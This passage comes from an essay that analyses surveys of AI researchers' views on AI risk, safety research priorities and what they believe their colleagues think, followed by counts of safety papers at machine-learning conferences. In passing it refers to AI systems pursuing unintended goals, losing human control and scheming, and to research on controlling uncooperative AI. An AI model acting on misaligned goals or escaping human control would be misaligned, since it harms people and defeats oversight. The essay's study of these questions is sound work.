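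Support for safety research has changed much more. The share of respondents who wanted it to have more priority rose from 49% of 167 in 2016 to 68% of 263 in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. The 19-point rise between the first two surveys is about four times its standard error, despite the small samples. Almost all of the increase came by August 2022, before ChatGPT made AI risk a common subject in the news. Respondents also judged priority relative to the current level, so if safety research grew between 2016 and 2023, those in 2023 were asking for an increase on a larger amount.

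It is less clear which kinds of safety research they wanted more of. Grace and colleagues gave respondents examples that included making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, formally verifying AI systems, studying long-term existential risks and developing policies to maximise AI's public benefits. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about finding and reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. The 70% therefore includes people who worry about extinction, people who worry about unfair lending decisions and people who want more policy research.

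The questions about Russell's problem, in which an AI gives people what they ask for rather than what they want, are narrower. Most respondents rated the problem as very important, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on today, perhaps because researchers who think a problem is both important and unusually hard might sincerely decide to work on something else.

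### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers that weren't blank, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and remain under human control.

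| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The team sorted the answers into about fifty categories, assigning each answer up to three. No worry dominates, since the most common one has only about three times as many mentions as existential risk, which ranks sixteenth at 3.4%.

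The ranking also depends on how the team drew its categories. One respondent wrote of the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is close to the wording of Grace's extinction question, but O'Donovan and colleagues use that answer to illustrate a separate category for disempowerment. Another wrote that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which illustrates a category for safety. The categories for existential risk, alignment, disempowerment, safety and advanced AI add up to 12%. This is an upper limit, since one answer can count in several categories and some answers about advanced AI or safety may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Harms from how people use AI would still rank well ahead, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

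Some respondents rejected the extinction scenario. One, whose answer the team classed under malicious use, wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". That person may be wrong about the risk but isn't hiding a fear of it. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Respondents' main worries varied with their opinions about AGI. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The latter were much more likely to name hype. This suggests that many researchers don't worry about an AI takeover because they don't expect AI capable of one. That isn't the whole explanation, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable also named a different main worry. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were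 also more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Career incentives may also influence researchers. A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Respondents who worked for companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their salaries may have shaped that opinion, or people who already held it may have been more willing to work in industry.

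### A belief isn't the same as a worry

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not", but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. The UCL question measures salience, or what comes to mind first when nobody has suggested an answer, while Grace's question measures belief, or how probable respondents think a catastrophe is once somebody has raised the subject. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and thought misinformation was already doing damage, Grace would find a median of 5% and the UCL team might find nobody who named extinction.

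Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86%, and manipulation of public opinion according to 79%. Next, both at 73%, were dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked seventh by level of concern. More than 30% of respondents thought that each of the eleven problems deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two teams obtained much the same ranking when they asked about worries, although they recruited different people in different years.

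Still, most researchers don't name extinction first, which suggests that many don't take the 5% very seriously. A 5% chance that everyone on Earth dies corresponds to about 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would attribute to fake videos. Someone who had thought that through and believed it would have good reason to name extinction first. Researchers may expect any catastrophe to be decades away, feel that it is somebody else's field, or have said "5%" as a polite way of saying that they couldn't rule it out.

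Both kinds of answer bear on whether researchers would speak up or change topic. In the decision rule from the previous section, v is the strength of a researcher's concern, and it is unlikely to be large for a worry that someone rarely thinks about. The 5% median therefore isn't enough to show that many researchers are alarmed but keeping quiet. It fits better with a field in which few people are holding back an urgent warning, but many would agree, if a colleague raised the subject, that the danger is real and deserves more work. They may not realize how many of their colleagues would agree with them.

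### The dispute over framing

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects to how Grace's survey frames the subject, and doubts that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis". O'Donovan and colleagues say the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the truth about the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how varied or uncertain their opinions are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

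The answers about losing control seem to support Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers. It mainly shows disagreement, with some respondents almost certain of a good future and others close to certain of a bad one. The researchers also warn that AI experts are not expert forecasters.

Asking researchers about extinction could lead them to take it more seriously. An open question avoids this but can understate their concern, because the answers don't distinguish a researcher who has considered extinction and rejected it from one who fears it slightly less than misinformation. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies to criticisms in a *FAQ* written by Grace. The *FAQ* notes that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything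 mentioned extinction. It also defends asking for guesses, on the grounds that people had often said nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and even rough numbers are enough to disprove that.

The 2023 survey's funding also invites suspicion, because it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please its funders, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. She has an interest in saying so, but the team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymised data, so a sceptic can check the results.

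### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 did not reply. If they were less worried than those who did, the survey exaggerates concern. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so an excess of junior respondents matters less than it might, but the concern about people keen to be heard is harder to dismiss.

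The UCL survey has the same problem, and the two teams count responses differently. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the lower one includes only the responses the UCL team analysed and the higher one includes everyone who started the survey. A fair comparison of the two surveys would divide the number of responses at each stage by the number of addresses each team wrote to.

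| Stage | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Grace's figure is 13.8% here rather than the usual 15% because it counts the 1,607 emails that bounced or failed. Her team did at least twice as well as the UCL team on every line. Paying people probably helped, since a trial group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing, and the UCL team offered nothing. AI Impacts also criticizes the UCL team for discarding a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only those from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which is a proper reason to exclude the others but still shrinks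 the sample.

A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. In Grace's survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share among all the researchers she contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, to 94%, if every one would have given at least 5%. Both extremes are implausible, so judging the survey's accuracy requires considering why people did or didn't reply.

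AI Impacts has several reasons to think that concern about AI risk had little to do with who answered its survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and never mentioned risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they were annoyed by questions about human extinction. Even if the 5% who quit were the least worried, the median estimate of extinction risk would still be 5%.

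Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But they can't have been numerous, since only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace then looked at respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little (the latter described as "I can't remember thinking about this"). Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%.

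This is her best evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. But if people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, that number may be little more than what people write down for "unlikely but not impossible". AI Impacts discusses a similar concern, that respondents who say 5% may mean something far smaller. However, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, so reflection doesn't seem to reduce the number to nothing, though people who were already worried also have more reason to think about the risk.

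Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates of extinction risk were higher, so including more of them would have made the field look more worried.

These gaps help in judging whether response bias could have produced each majority. If people who hold a view are k times as likely to reply as people who don't, the ratio of holders to non-holders is k times as high among respondents as in the field. The 70% who wanted more safety research outnumbered other respondents by about 2.3 to 1, so they would have to be at least 2.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else for their view not to be the majority in the field. For the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough,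 which is roughly how much response rates differed between men and women. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most AI authors wanted safety research to have more priority, but less safe to conclude that most gave an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at least a 5% chance.

The UCL figures are probably more prone to this kind of bias, because a smaller share of invitees replied and the team reported no comparison of respondents with non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. But if the people who answered were those who feel strongly about AI, one might expect existential risk to come up more than 3% of the time. The UCL sample also includes people Grace's misses, such as social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who use it.

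### Other surveys and other groups

Most other polls of AI researchers from these years found the same mixture of hope and concern. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share in the general public. Another 21% were simply positive. The Generation Lab polled 216 computer science professors in 2023 and found that 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

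The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. As with the UCL respondents, people who don't expect AGI soon have an honest reason to put off worrying about it. The progress of 2026 has weakened that reason, and some respondents may have changed their minds since the survey.

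People who choose to spend their time on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a poll ahead of a summit on existential security, and the 59 who let their answers be published gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among a Harvard University audience who answered a version of Grace's extinction question before the event began. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event about extinction are unusually worried about it. If Grace's sample had consisted largely of such people, its median would have been far above 5%. A small number of them would raise the mean but barely change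 the median, which may partly explain why her means are so much higher than her medians.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 in a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, while AI experts gave 3%. The question left out disempowerment, which partly explains why both figures are lower than those in Grace's survey. The gap between the two groups suggests that people who know a lot about AI but little about forecasting might overestimate the danger, though they might equally see something that outsiders miss.

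The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares expert forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The experts thought AI was five times as likely to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity if progress was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. If AI researchers reason similarly, the pace of the past three years should have raised their estimates of the risk. But those estimates may not have risen, since between 2022 and 2023 survey respondents' timelines moved 13 years earlier while their median estimates for catastrophe didn't change.

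In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. The two results aren't directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can feel most hopeful about slower progress and still oppose a policy of slowing down, for instance because rival countries might not follow, and people who want to halt the most advanced systems may be happy for the rest of AI to move quickly. But if the new majority is representative,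 many more researchers now hold a view that conflicts with what the largest AI companies are doing, and each of them has to guess how many colleagues agree.

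## What researchers think their colleagues believe

Asking AI researchers to guess their colleagues' opinions is the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance, but few surveys have done it. The best evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports on the NLP Community Metasurvey, which they ran in May and June 2022. They wanted to know both what NLP researchers thought and what those researchers believed their colleagues thought, because mistakes about colleagues' views can do damage. A longer preprint (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic, believing that the community doesn't value it and reviewers will reject work on it.

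Respondents read 32 statements and agreed or disagreed with each, fully or weakly. They could also answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to say. After each group of statements, they guessed what percentage of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues treated each guess as the midpoint of its band and averaged the guesses. They defined the field as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them, or 5%, completed the survey.

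| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess | Perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 87% | 71% | −16 |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 |
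| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | −6 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 |
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |

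Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, which means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power. Someone who doubted in 2022 that scaling could solve everything might have expected half of their colleagues to disagree, but about five in six shared the doubt. Michael and colleagues suspect that public excitement about ever larger models misled respondents about what the field thought. The statement's extreme wording may also have contributed, because respondents could have counted every colleague who was enthusiastic about large models as agreeing, although many of those colleagues would not have accepted the words "any important real-world problem".

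The result for neighbouring sciences, such as linguistics and cognitive science, looks most like the puzzle about safety research. A large majority wanted the field to do more with them, and only 11% of respondents guessed that the majority was that large. Michael and colleagues ask why so little of this work gets done if so many people want it, and suggest that the answers were partly wishful thinking, because few researchers know how to get useful results from it. If so, correcting researchers' guesses about their colleagues would have changed little. The same could be true of the 70% of AI authors who want more priority for safety research.

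Respondents' average guesses about their colleagues' views on AI risk were almost exactly right. They knew that a minority of researchers thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Any researcher who kept quiet about that possibility because they expected most colleagues to disagree was therefore right, and their silence was not pluralistic ignorance.

Neither of the two statements about AI risk measures support for safety research, though. Someone eager to build AGI could agree that its benefits deserve priority. The catastrophe statement also drew many complaints. Some respondents would have agreed with a statement about something milder than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose how to build and use them. Michael and colleagues argue that loose wording affects opinions and guesses equally, so comparing them is still fair. This is mostly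 right, but a respondent who read a statement in an unusual way could know colleagues' opinions well and still guess badly.

A guess can also look wrong because the sample is unrepresentative. Respondents were guessing about the whole field, but Michael and colleagues could compare those guesses only with the opinions of the 5% who answered. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional society, and academics were probably over-represented too. The average guess was that 61% of the field would agree that private firms have too much influence. Among respondents, 82% of academics and 58% of industry researchers agreed, so the guess would be about right if most of the field worked in industry. The gap on neighbouring sciences is harder to explain this way, because even among industry respondents, 68% wanted more such work.

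About three quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter. People who watch their colleagues argue about AGI online may be better than others at guessing how opinion on it divides, so the field as a whole might have guessed less accurately than the sample did.

### Guesses that drift toward half

In most of the survey's large errors, the average guess was closer to 50% than the true share was. This may just be the habit of answering "about half" when unsure, as Michael and colleagues mention. If a is the share who agree and g is the average guess, then drift of this kind means that

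g = 0.5 + λ(a − 0.5)

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely guesses follow the truth. When λ is 1, guesses are right on average. When it is 0, the average guess is 50% whatever the truth.

For scaling, a is 0.17 and g is 0.47, so λ is (0.47 − 0.5)/(0.17 − 0.5), or about 0.09. For benchmarks, λ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(0.88 − 0.5), or about 0.39. A least-squares fit to all 32 statements gives a λ of about 0.4, which allows a comparison between the real guesses and those that drift alone would have produced.

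| Statement | Agreed | Guess from drift alone (λ = 0.4) | Real average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much focus on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 65% |
| More insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| AGI should be a significant priority | 58% | 53% | 56% |
| Explainable models on the wrong track | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| AI catastrophe plausible | 36% | 44% | 37% |
| Scaling solves any important problem | 17% | 37% | 47% |

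Drift accounts for the entire error on benchmarks. Ordinary vagueness would have produced the same average even if respondents did not believe that many of their colleagues were happy with the emphasis on benchmarks. For scaling and neighbouring sciences, drift at this rate explains about two thirds of the gap. It could explain all of it if λ were lower for these topics, meaning that respondents knew even less about their colleagues' opinions on them than on others.

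The formula doesn't explain the guesses about explainable models, which are AI systems designed so people can understand how they reach their answers. When a is 0.5, the formula gives a guess of 50% for any λ, but the average guess was 36%. Researchers seem to have thought their colleagues were more satisfied with this work than they were.

Some of that 14-point gap may come from how Michael and colleagues calculated the shares. They left out people who didn't take a side, who made up nearly a fifth of respondents on some statements. Many of these people said they knew too little to judge whether a line of research was on the wrong track. If 20% didn't take a side, half of those who did would be only 40% of all respondents. But drift toward 50% would have raised guesses above 40%, and they were below it.

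Drift towards the midpoint also can't move a guess past it. Two thirds of respondents thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was 48%. This comes close to a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view without realising that they are in the majority. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public, or that colleagues may see the vocal critics as unrepresentative. The method can therefore detect when researchers underestimate their colleagues' misgivings, and on AI risk it found almost no error in their guesses.

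### The close match on AGI

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because drift produces hardly any error when about half of a group holds an opinion. Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives a perception gap of (1 − λ)(0.5 − a), which approaches zero as a approaches one half. If respondents had known nothing about their colleagues and had all guessed 50%, they would have been wrong by 33 points about scaling but by only 8 points about the importance of AGI. Their actual gap on AGI was 2 points, only 6 points better than uninformed guessing.

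Drift can also hide a real misperception. Suppose respondents thought the share was b, not the true share a, and their guesses drifted from b toward 50%. Then g = 0.5 + λ(b − 0.5). If λ was 0.4, the average guess of 37% on catastrophe corresponds to an impression of about 18%. That is half the true share, so researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible would have had twice as many colleagues who agreed with them as they supposed.

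The same calculation for AGI's importance gives an impression of 65%, above the true 58%, so correcting for drift doesn't show that researchers consistently underestimate concern in their field. λ may also differ between statements. Researchers hear a lot about famous controversies, so their guesses about AGI may hardly have drifted. In that case, the average guesses for both risk statements would be close to respondents' actual impressions of their colleagues' views.

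The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are not. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, the average guess was only 6 points below the true figure of 41%, but 31% of respondents chose the 0–20% band. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were in their guesses. Completely confident respondents had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5. Someone who chose the middle band for every statement would have been off by about 17 points.

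Under the earlier decision rule, each researcher acts on their own estimate of how many colleagues agree with them. Some NLP researchers may therefore have kept quiet about AI risk because they badly underestimated their colleagues' concern, while others overestimated it, leaving the average estimate accurate. In that case, correcting everyone's beliefs would have encouraged some people to speak and discouraged others.

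The match between guessed and actual views doesn't rule out pluralistic ignorance about AI risk, but it counts against the simplest version, in which a worried majority believes it is a minority. No majority of NLP researchers was worried about catastrophe in 2022. A narrow majority favored making AGI a priority, and the average guess also put support above 50%.

### How well other academics know their colleagues

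Michael and colleagues took their method from philosophy. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers on thirty central philosophical questions and asked them to predict the results. They suspected that a field's received wisdom might rest on "what most people think most people think". *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that, of the 1,974 philosophers they targeted at leading departments, 931 gave their own views but only 216 made predictions, which took much more effort.

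In their fuller 2014 analysis, Bourget and Chalmers found that the philosophers' predictions were off by about 15 points on average. On sixteen of the thirty questions, respondents identified the majority view but underestimated its support. For example, 87% accepted scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is, while the average estimate was 67%. Drift with a λ of 0.46 would produce this 20-point error.

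Respondents estimated that 68% of their colleagues thought aesthetic value was subjective, but only 46% did. Drift toward 50% wouldn't produce this error, because it would have put the estimate between 46% and 50%. Philosophers spend their careers reading and answering one another's arguments, yet they got the leading view wrong on this question and three others. Members of a field can evidently misjudge what their colleagues believe even when there is no obvious penalty for stating the majority view.

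Bourget and Chalmers also found that philosophers slightly underestimated support for their own views, by 2.5 points on average, and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4. Drift could explain this apparent reversal of the false consensus effect. Popular views have more holders, and drift lowers estimates of their support, so the average philosopher would underestimate support for their own views even if those views had no influence on the estimate.

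Younger philosophers tended to make better predictions, with a correlation of 0.29 between accuracy and year of birth. This fits the earlier suggestion that some researchers never revise their first impression of their field, though younger philosophers may predict better for other reasons.

In medicine and biology, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health for *Normative dissonance in science* (2007). They asked about norms that the sociologist Robert Merton had described, such as sharing findings openly, judging work on its merits and putting knowledge before self-interest. Scientists were asked whether they agreed with the norms, whether they followed them and whether they thought other scientists did (BITSS, *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*). Most endorsed the norms, but on average they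 thought other scientists' behaviour violated the norms more than it followed them.

Like the fraternity members at Syracuse, the scientists supported a norm and thought that everyone else ignored it. But they were judging their colleagues' conduct rather than beliefs, and they may have judged it correctly. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis in which over 14% of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by peers. In some of the studies it covered, up to 72% reported seeing questionable research practices. A scientist who believes that colleagues value openness as much as anyone but hide their data because of competition would have an accurate view of career incentives. Respondents may also have been kinder to themselves than to their colleagues.

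In the more recent *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, researchers estimated how many people in their discipline posted data or code online, and how many registered their hypotheses or analyses before starting a study. In every discipline, the average estimate for posting data or code was lower than the share of respondents who said they had ever done it. Part of this gap may arise because that share includes people who posted a dataset only once, years ago, whom respondents may not have counted when estimating how many colleagues post data or code. Still, the gap raises the possibility that machine learning researchers underestimate how many colleagues have done safety research, as well as how many support it.

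### Surveys since 2022

In 2024, AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, asked about 125 alignment researchers to rate statements twice, once for themselves and once for the alignment community as a whole. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents predicted very well which research directions their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years and wrongly thought the community did. They also expected colleagues to see improving AI's capabilities and making it safe as incompatible goals, when most disagreed.

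Alignment researchers overestimated how much urgency their colleagues felt, which is the opposite of the error that would explain a slow uptake of safety concerns. But everyone in the sample already worked on alignment, and AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on the online forum LessWrong. Respondents also estimated the community's overall view, not the share of people who agreed, so their answers can show that they misjudged which way opinion leaned, but not by how many percentage points.

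AE Studio ran a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents expected the community to rate AI risk and other existential risks as its most promising causes, with an average score of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, below the scores for causes such as global health. The predictions were closer to how the movement's funders spent money than to members' opinions, so members may have inferred what people thought from what received funding.

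Machine learning researchers could reason the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Companies spend heavily on making AI more capable, and a researcher who judges colleagues' opinions by this spending would underestimate their concern about safety. Similar reasoning could help explain why NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling.

Other recent work addresses related questions but does not measure what researchers think their colleagues across the field believe. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, asks members to predict the panel's answers, not those of the thousands of researchers outside it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the opinions of 119 AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the public. Its "perception gap" is the difference between the two groups' opinions, not a group's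 error about its own members' opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' own risk estimates and finds that those least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. It would be useful to know whether these experts think most of their colleagues are equally unconcerned.

No survey since 2022 appears to have compared what machine learning researchers across the field think about AI risk with what they believe their colleagues think. The NLP figures predate ChatGPT and cover only one part of the field. Since then, researchers have had many more chances to learn what their colleagues think, and also to be misled. In May 2023, for instance, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers who treated the signatories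 as typical might now overestimate their colleagues' concern, much as Vassar students overestimated how liberal their peers were.

The most useful missing figure is researchers' average guess at the share of AI authors who want safety research to have more priority, which is actually 70%. A future survey could obtain it with one extra question. A few more questions, about opinions that far more or far fewer than half of researchers hold, would let analysts estimate how much guesses drift toward 50%. If λ were again about 0.4, respondents with an accurate impression of the field would guess 58% on average, so a gap of 12 points would be no evidence of pluralistic ignorance. An average guess of 40% would be strong evidence, because drift can't make a majority look like a minority.

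## How the field's research priorities changed, 2009 to 2026

No recent survey shows what machine learning researchers think their colleagues believe, but the publication record shows what they worked on and when. The dates can help separate the three explanations. If researchers sincerely thought safety work was premature, they should have turned to it after AI became noticeably more capable. If they had misjudged their colleagues' views, they should have turned to it after a public declaration by respected scientists, even one that contained no new evidence. If career concerns kept them from safety work, they should have turned to it when money and jobs became available.

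### How much of the field's work is about safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class was for work on advanced AI systems and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Reliability and fairness had their own classes.

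| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose 25-fold in seven years, but nearly all of the increase came after 2022. Some of the increase may reflect a change in how authors describe their work. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it would have classified the same robustness research differently if its authors had started to present it as safety.

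Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar trend at ten conferences, three of them devoted to AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because both used similar definitions and language models from the same company, DeepSeek. Silva also checked a sample with another company's model, and its labels matched the originals 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper.

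The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment, but not most work on privacy. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

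Safety research by this definition grew 312% over that period, but its share of AI research stayed at about 2%, the same as in the previous edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. The rest of AI research was also growing quickly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic could have grown about tenfold there without increasing its share.

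Safety's share of AI research appears slightly higher in newer figures, at a little under 3%. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page reports that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical AI at nearly 200,000 articles and roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about two million. The Observatory revised its database between editions, which may account for some of the rise.

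In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. Papers that matched only safety keywords made up 2.8% of the total, close to Silva's 3.1% for the same years. But the counts consist largely of different papers. Silva found that only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety fell into Silva's own safety class. Most of the others were about reliability or used words like "safe" in another sense.

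| Count | Literature covered | What counts as safety | Share over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Systems doing their jobs with few side effects, including bias and explainability | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Technical safety, including robustness | 2.8% |
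| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 3.1% |
| Silva, four topics closest to catastrophe | The same papers | Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks | 0.04% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 papers from three conferences, 2019–2026 | Advanced systems and misalignment | 4.2% |

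The Observatory defines safety broadly but still reports the lowest share among the general counts, because it compares safety articles with the whole AI literature, much of which applies existing methods to fields such as medicine. Its count also stops in 2023, before the steepest growth.

Research on catastrophic risks is much rarer than the general counts suggest. Silva found 28 papers in six years whose main topic was controlling uncooperative AI systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The three-conference count includes 101 papers in those categories, or 0.2% of the total. Both counts leave out workshops, preprints and online forums, where much safety research appears.

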